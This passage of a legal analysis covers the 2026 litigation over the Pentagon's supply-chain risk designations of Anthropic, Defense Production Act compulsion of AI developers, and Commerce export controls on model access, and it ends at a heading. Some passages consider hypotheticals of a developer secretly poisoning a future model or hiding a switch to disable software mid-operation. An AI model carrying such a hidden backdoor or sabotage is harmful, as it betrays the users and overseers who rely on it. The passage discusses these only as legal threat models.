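Agencies began to comply the same day. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, suspended Anthropic's models on its shared AI platform, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude. An internal State Department message told staff "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The National Nuclear Security Administration issued stop-work orders.

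The formal findings came later. On 2 March Emil Michael, the Under Secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, wrote a four-page memorandum on the risk. Hegseth signed the determinations on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received notice of the determinations that day but, according to its opening brief to the D.C. Circuit (Anthropic, 2026), did not receive the § 4713 determination itself until 19 March.

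The Department's Chief Information Officer then ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products from all systems within 180 days and to write the prohibition into current and future contracts with defence companies. Lin dated the order 5 March, while the D.C. Circuit dated it 6 March, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Either way, the 180 days ended in early September.

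The war with Iran began on 28 February, the day after the two posts in which the President and Hegseth announced the exclusion. The war cannot explain why they announced it, but it was under way when Hegseth signed the findings and when judges first considered them.

### The March injunction and the April refusal

On 9 March, Anthropic filed a complaint in the federal district court in San Francisco and a petition for review in the D.C. Circuit, because challenges under each statute go to a different court.

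Lin, the judge in the San Francisco case, issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March. A judge can grant one before the final decision if the plaintiff will probably win and would otherwise suffer harm that a later judgment could not repair. SiliconANGLE's *Appeals court rejects Anthropic's bid to block Pentagon blacklisting* (2026) quoted her rejecting the "Orwellian notion" that the government could brand an American company a potential adversary in this way. The injunction suspended the two posts and the § 3252 designation. It did not require the Department to use Claude or stop it from moving to other suppliers by lawful means. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay, and both sides later agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

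On 8 April three D.C. Circuit judges refused to suspend the § 4713 designation. They weighed the harm to each side without deciding whether the designation was legal, which they said raised "novel and difficult questions". They thought Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, because it could not recover its losses from the government, but that the harm was mainly financial. They cited Amodei's statement that the "vast majority" of customers would be unaffected, and evidence that the dispute had made Claude more popular with the public. They gave more weight to their reluctance to manage military purchasing in wartime than to a contained financial risk to one company.

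The comparison probably erred in assuming that a stay would force the Department to keep dealing with a supplier it no longer wanted. Lin's injunction had left the Department free to drop Claude through ordinary purchasing decisions, and a stay from the D.C. Circuit could have done the same. A stay would mainly have helped other contractors, which could have kept supplying products built on Claude until the Department changed their contracts.

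The judges agreed to hear the case quickly. They told both sides to explain whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery, a question that became central in September.

### Why the district court ruled for Anthropic

On 27 August Lin decided nearly all of the San Francisco case in Anthropic's favour. She read "subvert" in § 3252 to mean covert action by an adversary, through hacks or hidden code, whereas Anthropic had stated its limits openly in a contract. Michael's memorandum had warned that the company might disable Claude during a military operation. The government stopped relying on that claim after Anthropic showed that it had no access to deployed models, and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly poison a future version. Lin replied that many software suppliers could do that if they wanted to, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any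 other "black box" model, which left the Department's distrust as the only factor unique to Anthropic.

Lin also found that the Department had skipped required steps. Hegseth declared that less intrusive measures were unavailable, but the record contained no evidence that anyone had considered one, and he discussed none in his six identical letters to Congress. The Department's rules call for the Under Secretary for Intelligence to write a risk assessment, but Michael wrote it while he was still negotiating the contract.

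The government's own conduct, including Michael's email of 4 March, made the stated fear hard to believe. In April, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Department, had begun deploying Anthropic's new Mythos model.

On the First Amendment, Lin concluded that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements. Michael's memorandum listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk level had risen. The government argued that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. Lin disagreed, because the two limits had been in place for two years while the Department praised Claude and gave the company a Top Secret clearance. She also found a breach of due process, because Anthropic had no chance to correct the Department's mistake about the company's access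 to deployed models before the exclusion took effect.

The ban on commercial dealings was the easiest part of the case because government lawyers admitted that no statute authorised it. They argued that Hegseth could not have meant what he wrote, but Lin treated the ban as a binding order, since contractors risked losing military work if they ignored it.

Lin set aside Hegseth's directive and the § 3252 designation and found a permanent injunction justified, but she left agencies free to end their contracts with Anthropic lawfully. She rejected Anthropic's claim that the President had violated the separation of powers, and she ruled for several agencies that had done nothing or had taken only interim steps.

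### Why the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon

On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the § 4713 designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, began the majority opinion with Anthropic's admission that it trains Claude not to perform certain tasks. These restrictions had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked "on more than one occasion". A recent dispute over an operation abroad had also left the Department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed.

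The two courts read similar evidence about that dispute differently. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation. Press reports that Anthropic put into the record identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, according to Bot Mutiny. Michael wrote that the episode raised "material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Lin observed that the record did not show what the executive's concern was or that Anthropic had tried to stop anything. Lin also noted that Amodei had told the Department before the designation that the company did not object to the use.

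The majority held that "manipulate" in § 4713 requires no bad motive. Katsas accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions", but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic could not access a model already in use, but this did not help its case, because the company shapes each new version through training and the Department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

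Katsas also accepted that Hegseth could choose a "clean break" over the delay and expense of examining each contractor's uses of Claude. This nearly removes Congress's requirement that lesser measures be unavailable. A full exclusion will almost always be quicker than a careful inquiry, so if speed is enough, an official can nearly always find that the requirement is met.

The majority called any failure to give advance notice harmless. The Department had sent its supporting materials on 19 March, Anthropic had responded, and Hegseth had refused on 3 June to reconsider. Anthropic filed a second petition against that refusal, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*, and the court combined the two cases. The majority rejected the due process claim because the need to act quickly allowed the Department to hear the company afterwards.

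On 18 August, five weeks earlier, the same court had taken a stricter view when Hesai, which makes laser sensors, challenged the Pentagon's decision to list it as a "Chinese military company". As Lin described that ruling, the government must give notice and a chance to respond before it attaches such a label, unless it shows a particular need for urgency. In Anthropic's case, the Department's best evidence of urgency was that the country had gone to war three days before Hegseth signed. But the Department gave itself 180 days to remove Claude, which left time to ask Anthropic whether a back door existed.

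The majority agreed that the First Amendment protected Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety. But it found that the Department had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on regulating AI.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and concluded that the word covers only intentionally subversive and deceptive acts. In her view, Congress did not intend the law to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes.

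### How both rulings can stand

Lin ruled on a designation under § 3252, and the D.C. Circuit ruled on a separate one under § 4713. Section 3252 has the narrower definition, which requires an "adversary" who might "subvert" a system, while § 4713 refers to a "person" who might "manipulate" a product. A supplier can meet the second definition without meeting the first, and the D.C. Circuit majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under § 3252. Lin could not set aside the § 4713 designation because Congress gave the D.C. Circuit sole power to review action under that section. Appeals from her court go to the Ninth Circuit.

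The constitutional rulings are harder to reconcile, because the First Amendment is the same under both statutes. Lin considered the § 3252 designation together with the two posts, whose language was some of her strongest evidence of motive, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed only the § 4713 designation. That may formally explain the different results, but Hegseth made both designations on the same day, relying largely on the same memorandum, so it is hard to believe that only one was retaliation. The majority can point out that there would have been no designation without the refusal. Lin's answer is that the refusal alone had led only to polite emails, and that the threats began after the dispute became public.

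In practice, Claude is partly excluded from government supply chains. Lin's ruling removed the legal force of the government-wide ban, the commercial boycott and the § 3252 designation, so civilian agencies may buy Claude. The § 4713 designation still prevents the Department from buying Claude and its contractors from using Claude in their work for the Department.

### Testing the word "manipulate"

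If a supplier hid a switch in its software and used it to turn off a radar during a battle, that would be a supply chain risk under any interpretation. It would also plainly be sabotage, so the majority did not need to read "manipulate" broadly to cover it.

A second supplier sells software that will perform any task, under a contract that openly forbids one use. The supplier has not altered the product's design or operation, so it should fall outside the definition even on the majority's reading. Anthropic's case was similar, because its usage policy for the Department was purely contractual. But the majority relied on Anthropic also training restrictions into its models, and seems to have treated the refusal as a sign of what a later version might do. On that reasoning, almost any company that updates its product puts itself at risk by refusing a use. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement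 would have to "[a]gree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

In the final hypothetical case, a model's next version declines tasks that the old one performed, with no secrecy and no ill will. The majority's reading fits this case best, since the developer has changed the design and the customer has lost a function. But it also fits every AI developer, because new models behave differently in ways their makers cannot fully predict, and the Department's other suppliers also train models to refuse some requests. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at the oral argument in May, Katsas worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work" and Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Both remarks would apply equally to OpenAI's or Google's models.

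If the definition covers every supplier, the only real limits left are that a designation must be necessary and that no reasonable lesser measure is available. Here the Department had an obvious lesser measure, because it already tests each new version of Claude before installing it and could reject one that refused too many requests. Katsas's concern has some force, since a military that cannot accept updates will fall behind, but that is a reason to change suppliers, which the Department can do without a designation.

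The wording of the statute partly supports both sides. In 2018 Congress wrote "any person" where the older law has "an adversary", and "manipulate" where it has "subvert", and courts usually assume that such differences in wording are deliberate. But if innocent changes count as manipulation, Congress had little reason to put "maliciously" before "introduce unwanted function". Henderson's reading seems better because it gives "maliciously" a purpose. It can also explain "any person", which would let an agency act against a criminal or a disloyal employee who is not a foreign adversary.

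### What contractors must do now

A company working for the Department of War may not use Anthropic as a subcontractor on that work. It may use Claude for other customers, including civilian agencies. The D.C. Circuit noted in its April order that the Department had not prohibited this. Since the removal order requires offices to write the ban into contracts, a contractor should first check the wording of each contract.

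The rules are less clear when Claude is only a tool. Suppose a defence company has an ordinary Claude subscription and its engineers use it to write code for a missile-tracking system. In the San Francisco case, Justice Department lawyers said the § 3252 designation would not forbid this, although the Department could do so by other means, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. That assurance was about the designation Lin has now set aside. Section 4713 also refers to subcontracts that use the supplier to perform the agency's work, which suggests that it would not forbid this use either, but a cautious company would get written confirmation from its contracting officer. It would also keep a record of which products contain Claude or code that Claude wrote, in case the use turns out to be forbidden.

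Trade associations told Lin that companies that had already built Anthropic-assisted work into their products faced "a compliance crisis with no clear guidance." The conflicting early rulings made planning harder. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, complained of "substantial business uncertainty" in Associated Press' *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*.

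### The harm Anthropic showed

Anthropic's clearest evidence came from the month before the injunction, when more than a hundred business customers contacted the company with doubts about working with it. One partner, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, replaced Claude with a competitor's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency. Defence contractors began to review their use of Claude, and many looked for ways to end it.

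The larger figures are forecasts. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related clients by 50 to 100 per cent, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". The government did not rebut this, but pointed to Anthropic's growth in the spring. Lin gave that growth little weight because her injunction was already in force by then. But Anthropic had assumed a ban across all federal agencies and a boycott by military contractors, and neither lasted. Losses from the § 4713 designation alone should be much smaller, but neither ruling gives a separate public estimate of them.

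It is also unclear whether the government has cancelled its contracts with Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit wrote in April that the Department had cancelled its contracts with the company, but government lawyers later argued before Lin that agencies had not yet terminated Anthropic's federal contracts.

### The rehearing petition

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider, before either the same three judges or the full court. Anthropic argued in its petition that the majority had given the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required, and that the ruling conflicted with earlier Supreme Court and D.C. Circuit decisions and with Lin's ruling on the parallel designation.

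Full-court rehearings are rare and need the votes of a majority of the court's active judges. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) nevertheless thought one likely, because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, but the dissent and the tension with the Hesai decision also make this a stronger candidate than most. The petition was still pending when Morse wrote on 20 November. Even if the court agreed to rehear the case, the exclusion would remain, because the court has never suspended the designation. Anthropic would have to win the rehearing, obtain a stay or persuade the Department to withdraw the designation.

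## Government power to compel an AI company

A government can order a developer to supply its products, or exclude the developer and go without them. Secretary Hegseth threatened Anthropic with both at the meeting of 24 February 2026. The main American law for compelling a supplier is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which Congress passed for the Korean War. The Act clearly lets the government put its own orders ahead of other customers'. It is much less clear whether the Act also lets the government rewrite a developer's terms or dictate how a model behaves.

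### Compulsion, purchase and seizure

Compulsion is a legal order to supply a product or service, backed by penalties. The company keeps its property, does the work with its own staff and gets paid. Compulsion differs from an ordinary purchase, which either side can decline, and from seizure, in which the state takes the property and uses it itself. A government that seized a model's weights would still need skilled people to train the next version.

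The original Act let the President requisition property. Congress allowed that power to expire in 1953, along with powers over wages and prices, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. The Selective Service Act of 1948 still lets the President take over a plant or other facility whose owner refuses certain orders for the armed forces. Those orders are for "articles or materials", a phrase that fits shells and trucks better than access to software.

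### How a rated order works

Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the President require a company to accept contracts the President thinks necessary or appropriate for national defence, and perform them ahead of its other work. The Act's definition of national defence includes energy, critical infrastructure and emergency preparedness. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, criticised presidents of both parties for stretching that definition further. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* gives missile production and deliveries of baby formula as examples of the Act's use.

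The Commerce Department's rules for rated orders are in part 700 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. They cover any "item", which includes technical information and services, so access to a model probably qualifies. A valid rated order has a priority rating, a delivery date, a signature and a statement that the rules apply. DX orders, for the most urgent programmes, go ahead of DO orders, and both go ahead of unrated work. The seller normally has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and 10 for a DX order. A seller that accepts must pass the rating on to its suppliers for whatever it needs to fill the order. A developer that needed more computing power to fill a rated order would therefore place a rated order with its cloud provider, which would have to serve it ahead of unrated customers.

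Rated orders are routine. The Pentagon puts a priority clause in nearly all its eligible contracts, according to The Conference Board, a business research group. Most sellers have no reason to object, because they wanted the sale anyway.

A seller must reject an order that it cannot fill by the delivery date, and must offer the earliest date it can meet. It may also refuse if:

- the buyer is "unwilling or unable to meet regularly established terms of sale or payment";
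- the seller does not supply that item or perform that service;
- the seller makes the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in the past two years;
- the buyer makes the item itself, unless the buyer is the US government; or
- filling the order would violate another rule or order that Commerce has issued under the Act or related laws.

Commerce can direct a company to accept an order despite these grounds. The company may not charge the government more or impose different terms than it does on comparable unrated orders.

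The Act also lets the President allocate materials, services and facilities. Commerce can order a company to reserve capacity for future rated orders, or to take or stop a particular action. It can also limit how much of a resource anyone may use for a given purpose. Commerce's rules allow allocation only when priority ratings would not secure enough supply or would cause severe disruption. Before controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the President must find that it is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise get what it needs without significantly disrupting civilian supply.

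A person who wilfully breaks these rules faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine would be negligible for Anthropic, which Bloomberg Government's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026) described as a $380 billion company. The possible prison term and the government's power to seek an injunction are more serious.

The Act protects a company from liability to the customers it displaces. If a developer moves computing capacity from a hospital chain to the Navy under a rated order, the hospitals cannot recover damages resulting from its compliance, even if a court later finds the order invalid. In 1976 a federal appeals court set aside a large verdict against the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas for late deliveries to Eastern Air Lines during the Vietnam War. The court accepted that even informal government pressure to put military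 work first could excuse the delays.

The Act gives a company a defence against liability but does not promise to pay its costs. On that basis, the Supreme Court refused in *Hercules v. United States* (1996) to make the government reimburse two manufacturers of the herbicide Agent Orange, which it had ordered under the Act, for what they had spent on veterans' injury claims. The Act also does not stop the hospitals from moving to another supplier.

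### Whether the Act is in force

The Act is in force as of 5 December 2026, but most of its powers expire on 11 December. A single sentence in a stopgap spending bill extended them to that date. The Congressional Record (2026) printed the bill's text on 1 September, and *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11* (Smith, 2026) reported that the President signed it on 2 September. Congress had not agreed on a replacement by 30 November, when *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) described another temporary bill as the most likely outcome. Such a bill could extend the Act again, but would not do so automatically.

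The Act also lapsed in October and November 2025. The law firm Haynes Boone advised at the time that, during a lapse, agencies could not issue new rated contracts or add ratings to unrated ones. They could arguably still place rated orders under an existing rated contract if it allowed the government to order in instalments. The Congressional Research Service says the Act's protection from liability does not expire. A lapse on 11 December would therefore prevent a new rated contract with a developer, but a company already filling a rated order would keep its defence against claims from customers whose orders were displaced.

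A bill before Congress would amend the Act and give it a longer extension of five years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*. The sponsors introduced the bill on 25 February, the day after Hegseth's threat.

### The threat of 24 February

The government had used the Defense Production Act on AI developers before, but only to obtain information. In 2023 President Biden issued an executive order under the Act that required companies to report on the training and safety testing of their most powerful models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

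Hegseth went much further, warning that if Anthropic kept its two limits, the Department might designate it essential to national security under the Act and compel it to provide Claude without them. This account comes from Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, who attended the meeting, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated it as undisputed. Some experts told the Associated Press that such a use of the Act would be unprecedented and open to legal challenge. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused the administration of trying to "extort American companies", and she and Senator Andy Kim warned that the move would destroy bipartisan support for the Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026).

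The Department never issued the order. Endrias and Rozenshtein noted that by 27 February the administration had apparently dropped the idea in favour of the supply chain risk designation. President Trump's post that day was not a rated order because it had no rating, delivery date or item to deliver.

The government's switch from compulsion to exclusion hurt its case in court. Judge Rita Lin wrote that using the Act would have meant Anthropic was "essential to national security rather than a threat to it", and she counted this among the evidence that officials did not really fear sabotage. Endrias and Rozenshtein note that the military reportedly used Claude in strikes on Iran within hours of the President's ban.

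A supplier can be both essential and dangerous, and depending on an unreliable sole supplier makes the danger worse. The two legal measures are still hard to reconcile here, because compulsion would have kept Claude in military systems with Anthropic training the updates, which nobody who thought the company might secretly poison a model would want. Lin's point is weaker against the D.C. Circuit's reading of "manipulate", which requires no bad motive. An official could believe that Claude was valuable and Anthropic was honest, but still consider the company's restrictions a risk.

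Hegseth also described the procedure slightly inaccurately. To issue a priority order, the government must find only that the contract is necessary or appropriate for national defence, not that the company is essential. The government could therefore issue one while contradicting itself less openly, but it would still have to explain why it was forcing a company it treats as a saboteur to sell to it.

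*What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) argues that the legality of such an order depends on what the government demands. The three orders below run from least to most demanding.

### Deliver the existing model first

If the Pentagon ordered a model that a developer already sells, on the developer's usual terms, and required the developer to serve military users first, it would be using the Defense Production Act as Congress intended. The developer would have to accept the order if it had the capacity, and could tell its other customers that the law required the delay.

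The developer's objection that the Act covers only factory goods would probably fail, because the statute and the rules both cover services. A free speech claim would also be weak, because supplying software on the usual terms is even less expressive than hosting a military recruiter. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Supreme Court held that Congress could require law schools to give military recruiters the same access as other employers, because hosting a recruiter does not express agreement with the military.

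The steel seizure case, *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, would not help the developer either. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the Secretary of Commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him six to three because neither the Constitution nor any statute gave him that power. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in a concurring opinion, which courts still follow, that a President's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action and weakest when it goes against Congress's will. Congress has authorised priority orders, so this order would have the strongest legal footing.

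But it would have achieved almost nothing in February, because the Pentagon already had Claude and the developer's usual terms included the two limits Hegseth wanted to remove.

### Deliver it without the usage policy

If the order covered the same model but removed the usage policy, the government would argue that the Act lets the President require a company to accept any contract the President considers necessary, including the contract's terms. It would read "terms of sale or payment" in the Commerce rules to mean price, credit and delivery, not restrictions on what a buyer does with the product. Anthropic had also negotiated away most of its restrictions for the Department, so the government could say that the company's terms were never "regularly established". If these arguments failed, Commerce could still direct the company to accept the order.

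Anthropic's best answer is that the statute allows the President to require acceptance of a contract "for the purpose of assuring such priority". A ban on autonomous weapons has nothing to do with which customer comes first. On the Commerce rules, Anthropic could point out that every version of its policy for the Department contained the two limits. Its commercial customers accept a stricter policy, so it is not discriminating against the government. A direction from Commerce would bypass the rules on refusal, but it could not give the President a power that the statute does not grant.

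The allocation power's wording is better for the government because it lets the President allocate services "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary. Read alone, that phrase might let him require the developer to waive its policy. But allocation means dividing up a limited supply, and the Pentagon did not complain of a shortage of Claude.

Recent case law also favours a narrow reading of the Defense Production Act. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that a power to "regulate" imports in an emergency did not include a power to impose tariffs. Endrias and Rozenshtein used the ruling to argue against the supply chain designation, but it also applies to the Act. In a part of the opinion that only three justices joined, Chief Justice John Roberts treated the lack of historical precedent for a claimed power as a sign that Congress had not granted it, even in an emergency statute. The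 government could reply that Congress has renewed the Act more than fifty times while presidents used it broadly. That history supports using the Act for many purposes, but it doesn't establish that a buyer may delete a seller's restrictions.

If the order exceeded the Act, the government would have a serious problem under *Youngstown*. The President would have to rely on his own constitutional powers, which were not enough to let Truman seize the steel mills during the Korean War. The case would be harder still because Congress let the requisition power expire, and the government would be claiming a similar right to take a product on its own terms.

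A compelled speech argument is weaker against this order because deleting a contractual ban does not force the company to say anything, and Anthropic could keep criticising the use in public. It could still argue that the government issued the order in retaliation for its earlier criticism, as Lin found of the first designation when she struck it down.

Overall, Anthropic has the better case. But the practical stakes are smaller than they appear from the legal argument, because the order would only remove Anthropic's right to complain about a breach it would probably never discover. If the model declined a task, the Pentagon would need Anthropic to change it.

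### Retrain it to drop a behaviour

Suppose the government orders Anthropic to train a version of Claude that selects and attacks targets without human approval. The government would start with the Act's definition of services, which includes work needed to develop a critical technology. Anthropic has already built special models for national security customers, so the government could describe custom training as a service the company performs. It could also cite Agent Orange, whose manufacturers had to follow a formula prescribed by the military.

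Anthropic would reply that it had never supplied a model for lethal autonomous warfare, and that the rules let a seller refuse an order for something it does not supply. The result depends on how broadly a court describes the product, since Anthropic sells "custom model training" but not "a model trained to kill without supervision". The narrower description seems right, because the broader one would let sellers refuse very little. A company that makes trucks does not supply tanks merely because it has modified a few trucks for the Army. The herbicide manufacturers, by contrast, already made similar chemicals.

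The compelled speech argument is strongest against an order to train a model to answer in a certain way. In 2016, a judge ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple argued that code is speech and that the government could not make it write code it objected to. The FBI found another way into the phone, and the government dropped the case before a court decided the question. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not force a designer to create wedding websites with messages she disagreed with. A developer could argue that training a model is a similar act of creation.

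The government would answer that nobody would mistake a military targeting system's output for Anthropic's opinions, and that instructions to a weapon are not a message to anyone. This reply is persuasive for targeting, but it would be much less so if the government ordered a company to train a public chatbot to defend the war. "Retraining" covers both, so a court would probably have to look at the particular behaviour being trained.

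An order to retrain would also be difficult to enforce. The Act excludes employment contracts from its priority power, so the government could not use that power to force individual engineers to stay. The criminal penalty applies only to wilful violations, and wilfulness would be hard to prove if the model still declined some requests, because the company could have honestly tried to remove the refusals and failed. *Youngstown* would apply as it does to the order without a usage policy, with the added difficulty that the government would be directing how a private company designs its product. Ordering an existing model is therefore a much safer use of the Act than ordering a new one.

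### What no court has decided

No court has ruled on whether a frontier model is a "material" or "service" under the Defense Production Act, whether a usage policy counts as established terms of sale, or whether a rated order can require retraining. Courts also have not settled when a model's output counts as speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, but that case did not involve government orders.

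The Act makes a test case less likely. A company that refuses an order risks prosecution if the order is lawful, while one that complies has a defence against claims from displaced customers even if the order is unlawful. The cautious course is to comply under protest and sue, but many companies would protest without suing. The government also has a reason to avoid a ruling, since it could no longer threaten companies with such orders if it lost.

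### Chinese and European powers

Chinese law gives the state broader powers and companies fewer grounds for refusal. Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with law. Article 14 lets the intelligence agencies ask for that help. The law doesn't require a war, a purchase order or a delivery date, and it has no exception for a supplier's established terms. It doesn't mention model training, but a duty to "assist" could easily cover technical work. The phrase "in accordance with law" formally limits this duty, but a company such as DeepSeek would have little chance of enforcing that limit against the security services in court.

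Under China's National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010, the national legislature's standing committee can decide on full or partial mobilisation when the country's sovereignty, unity, territory or security is threatened. Once the President issues the mobilisation order, the state may requisition civilian equipment, facilities and other resources, but must pay compensation. This power is closer to seizure than a rated order is, and could plausibly extend to a developer's data centres.

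The EU's Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act, which has applied since 29 May 2026, is much milder. It is meant to keep goods, services and workers moving across borders in a crisis. Once the member states' governments have activated its emergency mode through the Council, the European Commission can ask a company to prioritize an order for crisis-relevant goods. The company may decline, but if it accepts, the commitment becomes binding and the company risks a fine for breaking it. Because these requests concern goods, they may not cover a model offered only as an online service.

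The regulation leaves defence and national security to the member states, some of which have much broader powers to compel companies. French law lets the cabinet requisition any person, company, goods or services needed to meet a threat to the country's essential activities, its population or its territory. Mistral, the leading French developer, therefore faces a greater risk of compulsion from the French government than from the EU.

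## When access to a model counts as an export

A rated order requires a company to supply something, while an export control forbids it to supply something without a licence. Export rules developed around machines, blueprints and software that move from one place to another. A developer that sells access over the internet sends its customers only the model's answers. In June 2026 the Commerce Department nevertheless issued an order treating access to two of Anthropic's models as an export. It withdrew the order 18 days later, before any court had decided whether the department had the power to issue it.

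### The transfers that export law covers

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the Export Administration Regulations, which apply to civilian goods, software and technology that could also have military uses. Sending or taking an item out of the United States in any manner is an export, so emailing a file to Toronto counts. Sending the item from one foreign country to another is a re-export, and changing its user or use within a single foreign country is an in-country transfer.

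A deemed export is a release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The law treats it as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence, so showing a controlled design to an Indian engineer in Texas is legally an export to India. Showing the design to the same engineer in Germany would be a deemed re-export. A foreign person is anyone who is not a US citizen, a permanent resident (green card holder) or a protected person such as a refugee. The term also covers companies incorporated abroad.

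An export is not illegal in itself, and most exports need no licence. Whether an export needs one depends on the item, the destination, the user and the use.

A deemed export requires a "release". According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Commerce said in a 2016 rule that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release. Potential access is not a release, because it does not reveal the underlying technology.

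### Four things a developer might export

Source code is the easiest case because the rules name it. A developer exports unpublished source code by sending it abroad, and makes a deemed export by showing it to a foreign person in California.

Weights are harder to classify. Running a model from its weights resembles running object code, the machine-readable form of a program, and the deemed export rule does not cover object code. But the weights and architecture together make up the whole working model, and Harvard Law Review concluded that giving someone the weights is probably a release of technology. The classification matters only when the recipient is a foreign person in the United States, because sending a file abroad is an export whether it contains technology or object code. Weights published for anyone to download are generally outside the rules.

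The third candidate is the model itself, as "technology". The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the regulations, defines technology as information necessary for the development, production or use of an item. Unlike the formula for a missile coating, a general-purpose model fits this definition badly, because it can help with many products but is strictly necessary for few of them. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Commerce had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

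Most customers buy remote access, which doesn't show them the model's weights, architecture or code. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) described what crosses the border as "access to capability rather than possession of technology". An answer might still contain controlled technology if it explained how to make a controlled item. Law professor Alan Rozenshtein suggested that Commerce could control answers on this basis. That would justify requiring a licence for some answers, but hardly for every use of a model, including shortening an email.

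### The letter of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 to government bodies and selected companies, and Claude Fable 5, a version with extra safeguards, to the public. Amazon, which supplies and invests in Anthropic, then reported a weakness in those safeguards to the administration, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. In Axios' *Scoop*, an official said the administration had first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. Anthropic called the matter a misunderstanding.

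At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter, which tells one company that a named activity now needs a licence. The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required Anthropic to obtain a licence before any export, re-export or in-country transfer of either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (quoted in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). The requirement included deemed exports. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not say why the restrictions were necessary.

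The order did not forbid Americans in the United States to use the models, but Anthropic switched both off for everyone that night. It could see which account had sent a request, but not the citizenship of the person typing. Many business customers also build their own products on Claude, so a request may come from someone who has no relationship with Anthropic. Blocking foreign internet addresses would have missed every foreign person in the United States. Gizmodo reported that Anthropic had less than ninety minutes to comply, and a wilful violation of export law can bring up to 20 years in prison.

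The deadline and the lack of citizenship records are enough to explain the shutdown. With several weeks' notice, Anthropic might have asked customers to certify who their users were. The shutdown may also have served a political purpose, as Reddie remarked, because it showed every customer how disruptive the order was. The letter also applied to Anthropic's own foreign staff, so some of the people who worked on the models could no longer use them.

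Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* reports that more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions, and that the European Commission warned that such controls "should not be discriminatory".

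### How access came back

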